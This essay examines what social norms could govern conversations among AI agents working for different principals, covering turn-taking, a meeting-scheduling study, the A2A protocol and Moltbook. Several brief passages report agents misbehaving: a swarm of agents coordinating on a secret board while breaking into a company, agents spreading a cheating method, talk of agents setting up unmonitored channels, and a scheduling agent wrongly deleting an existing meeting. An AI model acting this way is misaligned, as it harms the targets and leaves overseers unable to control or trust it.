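# Social norms for AI agents: what they should say to one another, when, and how the rules could be specified

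## How AI agents came to talk to one another without shared rules

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools and send messages. Most of those messages still go to the person the agent works for, but since 2025 agents that work for different people and companies have begun to write to one another on message boards, in chatrooms and through software standards designed for this. Few settled rules cover when an agent should write, which subjects it should raise, what it should withhold, or how it should treat what another agent writes. Social norms for AI agents are rules that could fill this gap.

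In September 2026, Dorothy Chang, a venture capital investor at Flybridge, gathered 22 technology founders and investors for dinner in New York while 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. According to a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, her rules were that the chat would last 30 minutes, no agent could post links, and an agent could share only information its human had permitted it to share. Chang was cautious because agents can write inappropriate things, band together for something harmful, or post so much that they crash the site.

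Her own agent, Margot, opened with a common networking exercise, asking each agent to introduce itself and state an "ask" (a request for help) and a "give" (an offer of help). Some agents offered to compare notes on what makes an agent's output useful. Others misread the prompt and asked a question instead of a favour. Rhea, an agent belonging to Nitish Garg, founder of the AI company CellCog, was looking for guests for a podcast on which it interviews other bots about working with people. It offered to follow up "after the room". One agent complained that agents still depend on email. Another challenged the rest to name a decision that they could make together without their humans, and wrote that if nobody could, "we are discussing protocol theater". Infobae's *Mientras 22 empresarios cenaban en Nueva York, sus agentes de IA organizaron* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the evening,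 reports that the chat led to no operational decisions. Edmund Cuthbert, a founder whose agent took part, said that the agents "didn't achieve anything" but that it was "fascinating to watch them try".

Neither account mentions a broken rule, but the rules covered very little. The time limit and the ban on links applied only in the room, so neither would have covered a conversation that Rhea picked up afterwards with another founder's agent. Chang's rules also didn't specify who should speak next or what an agent should do with a stranger's offer.

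### One principal or many

Chang regarded the agents as representatives of her guests, closer to publicists or talent agents than to clones. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so Garg is Rhea's principal. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual working cycle, in which an agent receives a goal as text, drafts a plan in ordinary language, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. The language model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it memory, tools, instructions and message channels. When the model writes a tool request in the right format, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently because their principals have given them different instructions and memories.

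Companies often split a large assignment among several agents, and such a team has one principal. If two agents get in each other's way, the principal can rewrite their instructions or let them share a memory. Blunt messages do little harm within such a team. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents formed a secret message board while breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express reports that the agents used it to order one another to "hold" or "go" so they wouldn't interfere with each other's work. Those orders made sense because the agents were working on the same assignment, but an agent has no comparable reason to stop when a stranger's agent writes "hold".

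Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) illustrate the other case in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* with an example from their own work. Ratul Mahajan, a professor, has an agent that sends him daily updates on research topics. He picks out what might matter to his students and sends them questions. Tapan Chugh, one of the students, has an AI tool draft an answer from his literature review, then edits it and sends it back. In the arrangement the two have in mind, the professor's agent would put the question directly to the student's agent, and both people would get a notice at the end. This would save them time, but it would also mean that an agent with notes on several students writes, unsupervised, to an agent that works for one of them.

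Chugh and colleagues call a collection of such agents an "agentic society". It differs from a team in that the principals are independent and their objectives only partly agree, so the agents compete as well as cooperate. They also act on consequential tasks without a human in the loop. No common superior can settle a dispute. Agents with private material to guard can't pool everything in one shared store, which is a common remedy within teams. A developer can train one model in good conversational habits but can't control the others, since each principal picks its own model and configures its own harness. When Chugh and colleagues tested agents on scheduling meetings, even honest ones often failed to reach a satisfactory outcome.

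*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason why obedience to one's principal is not enough. AI researchers usually treat good behaviour as alignment, which means getting an agent to do what its principal intends. But two perfectly aligned agents can still come into conflict because their principals want different things. Leibo and colleagues argue that human societies work despite a good deal of misalignment that argument cannot remove. They attribute this to mechanisms for resolving and preventing conflict, including a shared sense of appropriate conduct.

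### What makes a rule a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper for the 2019 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and enough of them demand that the others do too. Standing in line for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other. Norms are also more specific than values such as fairness or dignity, which bear on many kinds of action across many contexts. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. The demand also varies in strength, since an action can be merely frowned upon or outright forbidden, so the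 paper's formal notation places each action on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed).

Chang's rules were a host's instructions to her guests' agents. Neither account of the evening describes one agent holding another to them, so by this test they were not norms, or not yet.

A convention has fewer requirements than a norm. Leibo and colleagues, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, define it as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Their example is saying "hello" when answering the phone. Something has to signal that the line is open, but any other word would work as well. People say "hello" because other people do. A pattern that spreads because it works better than the alternatives is a skill, not a convention.

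They turn this into a counterfactual test. Take an actor's memory $m$, in which people respond to some observation $o$ (the ringing telephone) with the action $a$ ("hello"). Now rewrite the memory so that in every such record people respond with $a'$ instead, and call the result $m'$. Slightly simplified, the actor is sensitive to convention if

$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a \mid o, m') < p(a' \mid o, m'),$$

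where $p$ is the probability that the actor produces the response. With the precedents rewritten, "hello" becomes less likely than it was before, and less likely than its replacement. (Leibo and colleagues' replacement is "duck duck duck".) For a human being this is a thought experiment. With a language-model agent somebody could actually run it, wherever the harness stores the memory as text.

The same formalism shows that a convention is fragile when it needs everyone to play a part. The probability that the whole group follows it is the product of the members' individual probabilities. If each of fourteen agents kept to its part 95% of the time, independently of the others, all fourteen would do so together only about 49% of the time. A single member can't fix this by switching to a better convention, because switching alone disrupts the old convention without establishing the new one.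 A large enough fraction of the group has to switch together.

A convention by itself also cannot restrain anyone who would rather do something else, so a group needs sanctions. A sanction is a penalty, such as refusing to reply, that a group imposes on a member who breaks a norm. Leibo and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. On their account, much of a sanction's effect is on third parties, because an actor that hears of someone else's disgrace learns what the group disapproves of and becomes less likely to do it. A behaviour is normative, on this account, when a pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite, provided that the sanctioning is itself a convention and holds among strangers, not just within a family or a circle of friends.

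The two accounts disagree about sanctions. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* leaves them out of the definition because a community might uphold a norm without ever needing to punish anyone. That seems right conceptually, but the definition with sanctions is more useful for agents with different principals. An agent whose principal profits from a breach needs some reason to hold back, and a demand from a stranger's agent is a weak reason if no sanction backs it. For such agents, a conversational norm is a shared and enforced expectation about who may say what, to whom and when.

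### A crowd without precedents

One of the first places where AI agents gathered in large numbers was Moltbook, a message board that opened in late January 2026, where agents post and comment while humans only watch. The most popular threads have been technical. More than 10,000 agents joined in two days, according to Fortune (2026), and Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* puts the number of verified agents at around 200,000. A community needs some history before precedent carries weight, and one that forms this fast has few precedents of its own. Its members presumably fall back on what their models absorbed from human writing and on whatever their principals told them.

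Such encounters will probably become more common, since personal agents are now a consumer product. Meta's assistant Muse passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI has launched a competing service called Dots.

### What a connection protocol settles

Engineers, meanwhile, have been writing a different kind of rules, called communication protocols, which formally define the format, sequence and meaning of the messages that programs exchange. A prominent one for agents is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google published in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June. The rules of version 1.0 were frozen on March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026). More than 150 organisations supported the standard by its first anniversary, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major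 Cloud Platforms* (2026). In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes it as the way agents discover each other, delegate tasks and exchange work.

Suppose a planning agent wants a driving route from another company's agent, which it has never met. (The sample request in Ghumare's guide is a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls.) Under A2A the exchange runs like this:

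1. The planner fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed location on the company's web domain. The card lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
2. The planner sends a Message, whose parts can be text, raw data, a web link or structured data.
3. The other agent either answers at once or opens a Task with its own identifier. The task moves from "submitted" to "working", may pause because it needs more input or an authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.
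4. The result arrives as an Artifact, in this case the route. Meanwhile the planner can ask for the task's status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address to which the other agent sends notices.

Neither agent sees the other's model, memory, tools or plans. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution", in which agents work together based on the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange.

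A2A regulates when an agent may speak in a narrow sense, because it enforces a sequence within each task. An agent triggers an error if it sends a status update before opening the task, and so does a client if it writes to a task that has already ended. But the client's next message can start a new task, so two agents could keep thanking each other across successive tasks without triggering an error.

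The A2A protocol does not cover the questions a well-mannered human assistant would ask. An exchange is valid whether or not the planner should have contacted the other company's agent, should mention that its principal is flying to a job interview, or should believe the other agent's reply that the toll-free road is closed. The protocol also permits links, which Chang banned from her chatroom, including links to malicious pages.

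Chugh and colleagues likewise complain that A2A and two similar projects connect agents but do nothing to make the outcome satisfactory. They add that A2A carries messages only between pairs of agents, so a room of fourteen agents needs arrangements that the protocol doesn't supply. The problem extends beyond one standard. Sander and colleagues classified nine protocols by the kind of counterpart an agent talks to, the form of the message content, how the protocol tracks interactions, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message formats are. They list privacy and policy enforcement among the open gaps.

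One can defend this as a sensible division of labour. The telephone network puts a call through whatever the two parties then say to each other, and "hello" became customary among the people who used it. The builders of A2A may reasonably expect manners to come from somewhere else. So far, agents with different principals have no generally accepted source of them, and a norm that governed their conversations would have to answer four questions:

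- When should an agent speak, and when should it wait or stop? Chang's time limit fixed the end of the conversation and left the order of turns open.
- What should it talk about? Margot's prompt supplied a subject, which some of the agents misread.
- What may it disclose? Chang left this to each guest's prior permission, which works only as far as the guest foresaw what would come up.
- In what manner should it deal with the others? An agent can request or command, and it can take another agent's claim on trust or check it first. Chang's rules were silent on all of this.

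## When an agent should speak, wait or stop

People follow rules about who should talk next, usually without thinking about them. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) worked out a set of these rules from recordings of everyday talk. AI agents break them in specific ways, and most proposed fixes restore one part of the turn-taking system.

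On this account, a turn consists of units such as a sentence, a clause or a single word, and listeners can usually predict where a unit will end. At each such point people have these options, in this order:

1. If the speaker has picked someone out, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak next, and nobody else does.
2. If the speaker has picked out nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
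3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on, and the same options return at the end of the next unit.

Without this order, the person who was asked and a bystander with something to add would both have a claim to the turn. Option 2 still produces collisions, because whoever starts first gets the turn. In the recordings, people often start at the same time, but the overlap is short because one of them stops.

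Option 2 doesn't require anyone to speak, so silence is acceptable unless someone has asked you something. The rules also don't settle when a conversation is over, so closing one takes separate rules. Sacks and colleagues add only that a conversation rarely ends right after a turn that selects the next speaker.

### Why an agent answers everything

An agent with a simple harness has no counterpart to option 2. The harness calls the model whenever a message comes in, and the model then writes something. Developers train chat models largely on exchanges with a single user, where nearly every message needs an answer. Chugh and colleagues remark that models also tend to go along with any request, because developers usually train them to be helpful. The agent therefore behaves as if every message made it the next speaker. This does little harm when the other party is human, because the human eventually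 stops, but two agents of this kind never stop replying to each other.

A harness can let a model stay silent by treating an empty or specially marked reply as a decision to send nothing. The model still has to judge when to do so.

Agents also can't resolve a collision the way people do, when one speaker notices that another has started and gives way. A message arrives only after its sender has finished it, and a model that is busy writing doesn't normally see incoming messages until its next call.

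### The scheduling study

Chugh and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested how much this matters with a simple task, scheduling meetings. In one scenario, each student wants a separate 30-minute meeting with a professor, whose calendar also includes time for grant writing and paper revisions. In the other, the professor needs a single 30-minute slot for a staff meeting with teaching assistants (TAs), whose courses leave them few free times in common. The number of students or TAs was one, three, five or seven, and every case had more than one solution.

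Each person had an agent with access to their calendar, running on a harness for personal agents called OpenClaw. In one configuration all the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the other, which I'll call "mixed" in the table below, one agent (typically the professor's) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest used GPT-5.4. All the agents in these experiments were honest, and they communicated in one of three ways:

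- E1, separate sessions: agents send private messages, and each agent keeps a separate model context for each counterpart.
- E2, shared session: agents send private messages, but each agent keeps all its conversations in one context.
- E3, group chat: everyone receives every message, in the same order. This applied only to staff meetings with more than one TA.

Chugh and colleagues ran each combination ten times. A run counted as a success if all the agents agreed on the meeting times and every earlier commitment stayed on the calendars. For a staff meeting with five TAs, the results were as follows (messages are the average per run, plus or minus one standard deviation):

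| Setting | GPT-5.4 success | GPT-5.4 messages | Mixed success | Mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, separate sessions | 30% | 242 ± 18 | 0% | 111 ± 47 |
| E2, shared session | 50% | 237 ± 14 | 80% | 185 ± 68 |
| E3, group chat | 60% | 10 ± 3 | 80% | 46 ± 31 |

If a professor's agent privately asks five TAs when they are free, each TA replies, and the agent tells each one the result, the exchange takes 15 messages, or 20 if every TA confirms. The GPT-5.4 agents sent about 240 in private conversations.

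With only ten runs per setting, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%. With a single TA, the professor's agent has only one counterpart, so it should make little difference whether sessions are separate or shared. Yet the GPT-5.4 agents succeeded in 50% of those runs with separate sessions and 80% with shared ones, which suggests that the results are noisy. I would therefore not read much into a gap of two or three runs anywhere in the study.

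Success generally fell as more people took part. When students sought individual meetings over separate sessions, the GPT-5.4 agents succeeded in every run with one or three students and in 60% of runs with five. The mixed configuration's success rate fell from 90% with one student to 70% with three and 60% with five. Sharing the session changed little here, because the problem was how the professor's agent booked meetings. It typically gave out slots as requests came in and didn't revisit earlier bookings, so it turned later students away even though a timetable existed that suited everyone. An agent that waited for all the requests before answering any could have avoided this without rebooking anybody. In some runs, a student's agent wrongly deleted an existing meeting with the student's adviser to make room for the new one.

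Despite these failures, the models seem able to read a calendar. Microsoft reports near-perfect completion rates for several models, including GPT-5.4, on its own test, *SocialReasoning-Bench*. But in the scheduling part of that test, one assistant handles a meeting request from only one other agent, on a single day's calendar. The Washington agents also did well at booking a meeting for one student. Their difficulties show up in the number of messages and in what happens when more agents join.

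### Acknowledgment loops

With one student, one professor and separate sessions, the two GPT-5.4 agents booked the meeting in all ten runs. They exchanged an average of 162 messages per run (standard deviation 105).

Most of that had nothing to do with the meeting. After one agent confirms the booking, the other agent's harness passes the confirmation to its model, which writes an acknowledgment. Because the acknowledgment is a new message, the first agent's harness calls its model again, which replies with a pleasantry, and so on. Chugh and colleagues found that the agents also often sent each other their internal reasoning, which prolonged the loops. An evaluation that counted only bookings would have given these agents a perfect score.

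In the mixed configuration, runs averaged only 19 messages, with a standard deviation of 28. Since a message count can't fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average suggests that most runs were short and a few were very long. A loop between two agents continues only while both keep replying, so either agent can end it by stopping. That may be why changing one of the two models made such a difference, though Chugh and colleagues didn't test this separately. If so, when agents have different principals, each principal could protect itself from loops without the others' cooperation.

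### Split bookings

The staff meeting failed in a different way. Suppose the professor's agent asks everyone for their free times, as the Claude agent tended to do. Under separate sessions, the answers from two TAs' agents, B and C, arrive in different sessions. When the model replies to B, its context includes only B's session, so C's free times are missing. It may then agree on one time with B and another with C, splitting the group meeting into several, or it may go back and forth with both and never find a common time.

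The mixed configuration failed every run with three or more TAs in this setting. The GPT-5.4 agents did somewhat better, succeeding in 50%, 30% and 20% of runs with three, five and seven TAs, apparently because their approach needed less coordination. The professor's agent usually picked a time that was free on its own calendar and proposed it to each TA. If that time suited everyone, the separate conversations all reached the same result. If one TA had a conflict, the agents often failed to find an alternative.

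The mixed configuration's success rate with seven TAs rose from 0% to 90% once the professor's agent kept all its conversations in one context. This is the only large effect in the study that ten runs are clearly enough to support, because two equally good settings would almost never differ by nine successes by chance.

The shared session has drawbacks, however. When students sought individual meetings, the Claude agent frequently sent them updates about other students' bookings, which their agents then acknowledged. With five students, the average number of messages per run rose from 63 to 178, while the success rate stayed at 60%. The updates are also a privacy problem. In addition, the shared session depends on a go-between. The TAs' agents never wrote to one another, although they could have, so everything passed through the professor's agent. That is fine for a staff meeting but less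 so for a negotiation among companies, which wouldn't want a rival's agent to collect everyone's constraints.

### Replies that cross

Group chat gives every agent the same information without a go-between. Chugh and colleagues report that it used 20 to 25 times fewer messages than shared sessions for the GPT-5.4 agents and 3 to 10 times fewer for the mixed configuration. They also report that the mixed configuration succeeded less often in group chat than with shared sessions, especially in larger groups. With three TAs the difference is a single run (90% against 100%) and with five there is none, so the evidence for this comes mainly from the runs with seven.

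What went wrong in the group chats is easiest to see with three agents, and Chugh and colleagues give an example:

1. Alice's agent proposes Tuesday to Bob's and Cara's.
2. Bob's agent accepts. Cara's asks for Wednesday instead.
3. Alice's agent replies to Bob's acceptance before Cara's request has reached it. Bob's agent replies to Cara's request before it has processed Alice's latest message.
4. Alice's agent now reads Cara's request and Bob's reply to it, concludes that everyone prefers Wednesday, and starts to write a message on that basis. While it is writing, a message arrives in which Cara's agent reverses its position.

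The agents have now swapped positions without agreeing, and their proposals can keep changing. This can happen even though the network delivers messages to everyone in the same order, because each agent starts its reply before it has read the latest message. In one run with seven TAs, the Claude agent kept waiting for free times that the TAs' agents had already supplied.

When people start speaking at the same time, they lose only a syllable or two, but when agents do, each sends a complete message that can trigger more replies.

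### Speaking only when mentioned

The simplest remedy is to keep an agent quiet until someone calls on it. The OpenClaw harness does this by default in group chats on services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord, according to *Groups*, a page of its documentation from around April 2026. An agent in a permitted group replies only if someone mentions it, though its owner can lift the restriction. The harness stores the other messages so that the agent has the background when someone does mention it. This keeps option 1 of the human rules and drops the other two.

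If every agent waits to be mentioned, nobody answers an open question. At Chang's dinner, Margot asked the whole room for introductions. If all the agents had waited for a mention, none would have answered an untagged request. Tagging all thirteen of the others would have solved that problem but invited thirteen replies at once, each written without seeing the rest.

The rule does not reliably stop loops either. On services that record which message a reply belongs to, OpenClaw treats a reply to an agent's message as a mention. This lets a person follow up without typing the agent's name again, but two agents that use the reply function could keep prompting each other to respond indefinitely. The rule also applies only to groups, whereas the 162-message exchanges took place in private conversations.

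### Judging whether to speak

A more ambitious approach is to let the agent speak without being asked, as people do under option 2, but only when it has something useful to add. Anthropic has tried two versions of this in Claude Tag, which places the company's model Claude in workplace Slack channels.

In the first, a small classifier looked at each new message on its own and decided whether Claude should act. This takes little compute, but it misses anything that takes more than one message to see. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives the example of two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are investigating the same software bug. Priya posts a theory and Devon posts evidence that bears on it. Neither asks for help, so the classifier twice decides that Claude should do nothing, which is correct for each message taken alone. Yet the two messages together describe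 a job that neither engineer has time for.

In August 2026 Anthropic removed the classifier and let Claude decide what to do based on the whole channel, its memory and any standing instructions. Claude can now reply briefly in the channel, start longer work in a separate thread, add the message to work already under way, or stay silent. In Priya and Devon's case, it opens a thread, starts the investigation and brings both engineers in. Anthropic grades these choices by how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better placed to respond. If Claude repeatedly finds it has nothing to add, it stops following the channel until someone tags it. Any member can also switch off its unprompted replies.

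Anthropic says that Claude is now "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond and when not to. It doesn't say what it measured or how often the earlier version got it wrong, so the figure is hard to use. The drawback is clearer, since Claude has to process far more text even though it stays silent most of the time. Anthropic currently doesn't count the extra context toward customers' usage and spending limits, but processing it still costs money.

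It is also unclear how well this would work among agents with different principals. Claude Tag works alongside a team, and its developer sets the standard for when to speak. If five companies' agents were reading Priya and Devon's messages, each might reasonably conclude that the bug needed investigating, and the engineers would get five investigations. An agent can judge well whether a contribution is useful without knowing whether another agent is about to make the same one.

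*Think-Before-Speak* (2026) describes a system that makes such intentions visible. In its simulated deliberations, each agent first evaluates the discussion internally, then forms an intention to speak, and then makes a public statement. A program called an orchestrator coordinates the process. The system is designed to help researchers study how private evaluation leads to public speech, not to complete tasks more reliably, so it offers no direct evidence on scheduling failures. Still, a harness could check agents' intentions to speak for conflicts before any of them writes a full message.

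### Granting the turn first

Chugh and colleagues propose to do this with a stricter rule. The harness would call the model only after the group had agreed on who speaks next and what kind of contribution is due. In the example with Alice, Bob and Cara, Bob's agent would accept Tuesday, and Cara's agent would receive that acceptance before writing its own reply. Alice's agent would start its answer only after receiving both replies.

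Computer scientists call this pessimistic concurrency control because it prevents conflicts. The optimistic alternative lets everyone proceed at once, then discards whatever conflicts. Databases can do that because they can hold back a change or undo it. An agent, however, may act while it composes a message. If a student's agent has already deleted a meeting with an adviser, discarding the message it was writing won't restore the meeting.

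Taking turns slows the group down. If each reply takes 20 seconds, seven agents that write one after another need 140 seconds for a round that would take 20 if they all wrote at once. The group also has to communicate to agree on who speaks next. A malicious agent might exploit the rule to keep others from ever getting a turn, so Chugh and colleagues require a guarantee that every honest agent eventually gets to speak. They haven't measured how large the slowdown would be, and they list this as an open question.

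Not every contribution has to wait for the one before it, though. When seven TAs report their free times, none of them needs to see the others' answers first. Chugh and colleagues would handle this with an operation called a gather, in which a facilitator asks once, collects all the replies and then sends the result to everyone. With seven TAs, a gather takes nine messages, while in the group chats the GPT-5.4 agents averaged 13 and the mixed configuration averaged 52. A gather does need a way to handle a TA's agent that never answers, such as a deadline or a minimum number of replies.

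This makes the agents' exchange less like a conversation and more like a debate or a formal meeting, where someone fixes the order of turns beforehand. I think that tradeoff is reasonable for a task whose steps are known in advance, such as scheduling a meeting. A fixed order would suit Chang's chatroom less well, because the point of the evening was to see what the agents would bring up.

### Stopping

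None of this fully settles when agents should stop, because they can take orderly turns and still get stuck in an acknowledgment loop. The crudest solution is an external limit, like Chang's 30 minutes. This caps the waste, but it applies whether or not the agents have finished. A limit long enough for seven TAs with awkward timetables also lets two agents keep exchanging pleasantries well after they have made a simple booking.

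A better rule would tie the end of the conversation to the task. Chugh and colleagues suggest that agents agree in advance on a contract, a formal protocol for the task, which could specify that messages stop once the booking is complete. That would have removed most of the messages between the student's agent and the professor's without affecting any bookings. Someone would have to define "complete" beforehand. This is easy for a meeting, since the same time has to appear on everyone's calendar, but a conversation between agents that are only looking for ways to help each other has no such end point.

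## Which subjects agents should raise with one another

A meeting request gives two agents a subject as well as an end point. Without one, they need some other way to tell what belongs in the conversation. For human talk, the best-known answer comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Grice spelled this out in four groups of maxims:

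- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

People can cooperate in this sense without sharing any deeper goal. In one of Grice's examples, two people want a car mended, though each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Agents with different principals are often in a similar position, because they may share only the purpose of a single conversation.

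### What relevance and quantity require

Suppose Ines's boiler has failed, and her agent is arranging a repair with the heating company's agent, which asks when an engineer can come. A good answer would be "Thursday after 2 pm or Friday before noon. The pressure gauge reads zero." The company's agent didn't ask about the gauge, but the reading is relevant because the engineer may need to bring a particular part.

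A bad answer would be: "Ines has physiotherapy on Thursday morning but is free after 2 pm. From Saturday she's in Lisbon, so the flat will be empty for ten days. She may replace the boiler anyway. Which model do you run on?" The repair would probably still go ahead, because the answer includes a usable time. But the company doesn't need to know about the physiotherapy or the empty flat, and neither principal asked the agents to discuss which model they run on.

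The remark about replacing the boiler is a harder case, because a company that sells boilers would find it highly relevant. But Ines sent her agent to arrange a repair. An agent should judge relevance by the purpose its principal accepted, even if the other side would like to know more.

Grice was unsure whether saying too much breaks the cooperative principle or just wastes time. He suggested that it can raise side issues, and that hearers may assume the extra information was included for a reason. Both risks apply to agents, because everything in a message enters the other agent's context and can prompt a reply.

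Saying too little can also mislead. If someone asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France", they will conclude the speaker doesn't know the town. If Ines's agent tries to protect her diary by answering only "this week is difficult", the company's agent may conclude she has no free time. Grice's solution is to opt out openly, as people do when they say their lips are sealed. Ines's agent could offer Thursday afternoon and say it won't discuss the rest of her week.

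### What agents discuss when nobody assigns a subject

Moltbook, a message board for agents, is the largest available record of what they write about when they have no assigned task. Within three weeks of its launch, it held over 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments in more than 17,000 communities, according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026). *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) notes that the subjects include debugging, philosophy, cryptocurrency, affectionate stories about humans and a religion called crustafarianism.

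*Let There Be Claws* (2026) used software to group early Moltbook posts by similarity. These were some of the largest groups:

| Group | Posts |
|---|---|
| Chinese-language posts about AI agents and identity | 644 |
| Agents' memory, sessions and context | 333 |
| Introductions by new agents | 291 |
| Posts centred on one AI persona, MizukiAI | 227 |
| Identity-verification messages | 193 |
| Advocacy of the cryptocurrency Nano | 172 |
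| General cryptocurrency commentary | 156 |

The two cryptocurrency groups together are about as large as the one on memory. The software grouped the Chinese posts at least partly by language, so that group is weaker evidence than the others of which subjects agents discuss. Nearly a third of the grouped posts were machine-generated boilerplate. One MizukiAI title appeared 413 times across the whole dataset, which looks like a coordinated campaign for attention.

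The popular threads are mostly technical and give a more flattering picture. The Indian Express quotes a post from September 2026 in which one agent warned about a security weakness in how agents load new skills. Another replied, "This is a heavy truth, baby", which adds nothing useful to a reader. Popular threads are also a small part of the site. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes.

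The German research centre CISPA studied 44,411 posts and found that the conversation shifted toward opinion, promotion and politics, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). The magazine also cites a finding that agents make about ten statements for every question they ask.

None of this shows what agents would discuss if people left them alone. The security company Wiz estimated that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents registered soon after launch, or about 88 agents each. People may have had a large part in some of the most widely shared posts. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* also traces much of what agents write to whatever is in their context at the time, including the files that describe their identity and how they should behave. Agents may write so much about memory partly because their harnesses give them memory files to manage.

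Exame reports that in a more controlled test in 2025, Anthropic let two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other without a goal. By around the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and collective consciousness, with some Sanskrit, emojis and silence. The test used two copies of one older model, so it is weak evidence of how a mixed group of current agents would behave. But it suggests that agents who start talking without a purpose won't necessarily find a useful one.

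### The case for keeping to the task

These findings lend some support to a strict rule that an agent should discuss only what its task requires. Supporters of this rule can argue that other talk uses resources and risks leaking information or committing a principal to something they didn't choose.

The cost grows faster than the number of messages. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the conversation so far each time. If all messages have length $L$ and each call includes every earlier message, then the models in a conversation of $n$ messages have to read

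$$L\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1)) = \frac{L\,n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Ten messages require $45L$ of reading and twenty require $190L$, so doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the reading. Developers can reduce the computation by storing text that the model has already processed or by shortening the history, but a digression still takes up space in later calls.

An agent that discusses only Thursday's repair is less likely to leak Ines's travel plans, because it has less reason to look them up than one making small talk. Small talk can also lead to unwanted commitments. Rhea's offer to interview other guests at the New York dinner was harmless, but an agent trying to be friendly could just as easily offer a discount, which the other side may expect its principal to honour.

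Open talk also exposes agents to other agents' instructions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a study by Manik, which found language that encourages action in 18.4% of Moltbook posts. Exame gives the sample as 39,026 posts. Such language can be harmless, as in "restart the server after you change this setting", so the figure doesn't measure how often following it would do harm.

A task-only rule is less effective against acknowledgment loops like those in the scheduling study, because thanking another agent for a booking is still somewhat related to the task.

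### The case for open exchange

The opposing view is that agents can learn a lot from one another if they are allowed to talk about more than their current assignments. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares Moltbook to Stack Overflow, where working software developers answer one another's questions. Moltbook's agents likewise work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding agents. If one agent finds out why a calendar tool fails and explains it publicly, it could save thousands of others the same work.

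Some researchers see this kind of exchange as central to how AI will develop. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, treat intelligence as plural and social, and reject the idea that superintelligence will arrive as a single enormous mind. In September 2026 the DeepMind Institute, a research initiative of Google's AI division, published an essay along similar lines, co-written by Agüera y Arcas. According to the Indian Express, the essay argues that one-on-one conversations with AI will soon give way to collective interactions, in which agents could outnumber humans. In an interview, Agüera y Arcas compared this to teamwork and said that human knowledge is itself collective.

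That is mainly a forecast, and it doesn't mean every agent should be free to raise any subject. People on teams also benefit from talking to each other, but a lawyer doesn't discuss one client's case with another client.

The evidence is also mixed on how much agents gain from working in larger numbers. Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel speeds up work on many problems but helps much less with harder ones, where the gains often diminish very quickly. His argument concerns many agents working on the same problems. Agents with different principals may have more to offer each other, because they have used different tools and run into different bugs.

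Moltbook doesn't yet show that agents learn much this way. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* suggests that apparent social learning there may be only a short-term response to what an agent has just read, since individual agents lack persistent social memory. Moltbook's ratio of statements to questions is also unlike that of a site where people go for help. Still, a fix can be useful even if no agent remembers it, as long as another agent can find the post later.

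A Google DeepMind experiment gives better evidence that information spreads among agents, though the agents all worked for the same researchers. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures and could use a message board, a shared knowledge base and direct messages. Within an hour, some found a way to cheat, and the method quickly spread through the knowledge base and direct messages. Other agents then used the same channels to warn their peers, file complaints and propose fixes.

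Supporters and opponents of open exchange can both cite this result. Sharing made the cheating worse, but it also spread the warnings. A rule that allowed each agent to discuss only its own conjecture would have banned both kinds of message. The DeepMind researchers argue that denying agents legitimate channels only encourages them to set up unmonitored ones. That may be true, but the experiment as reported gave all its agents legitimate channels, so it didn't test this claim.

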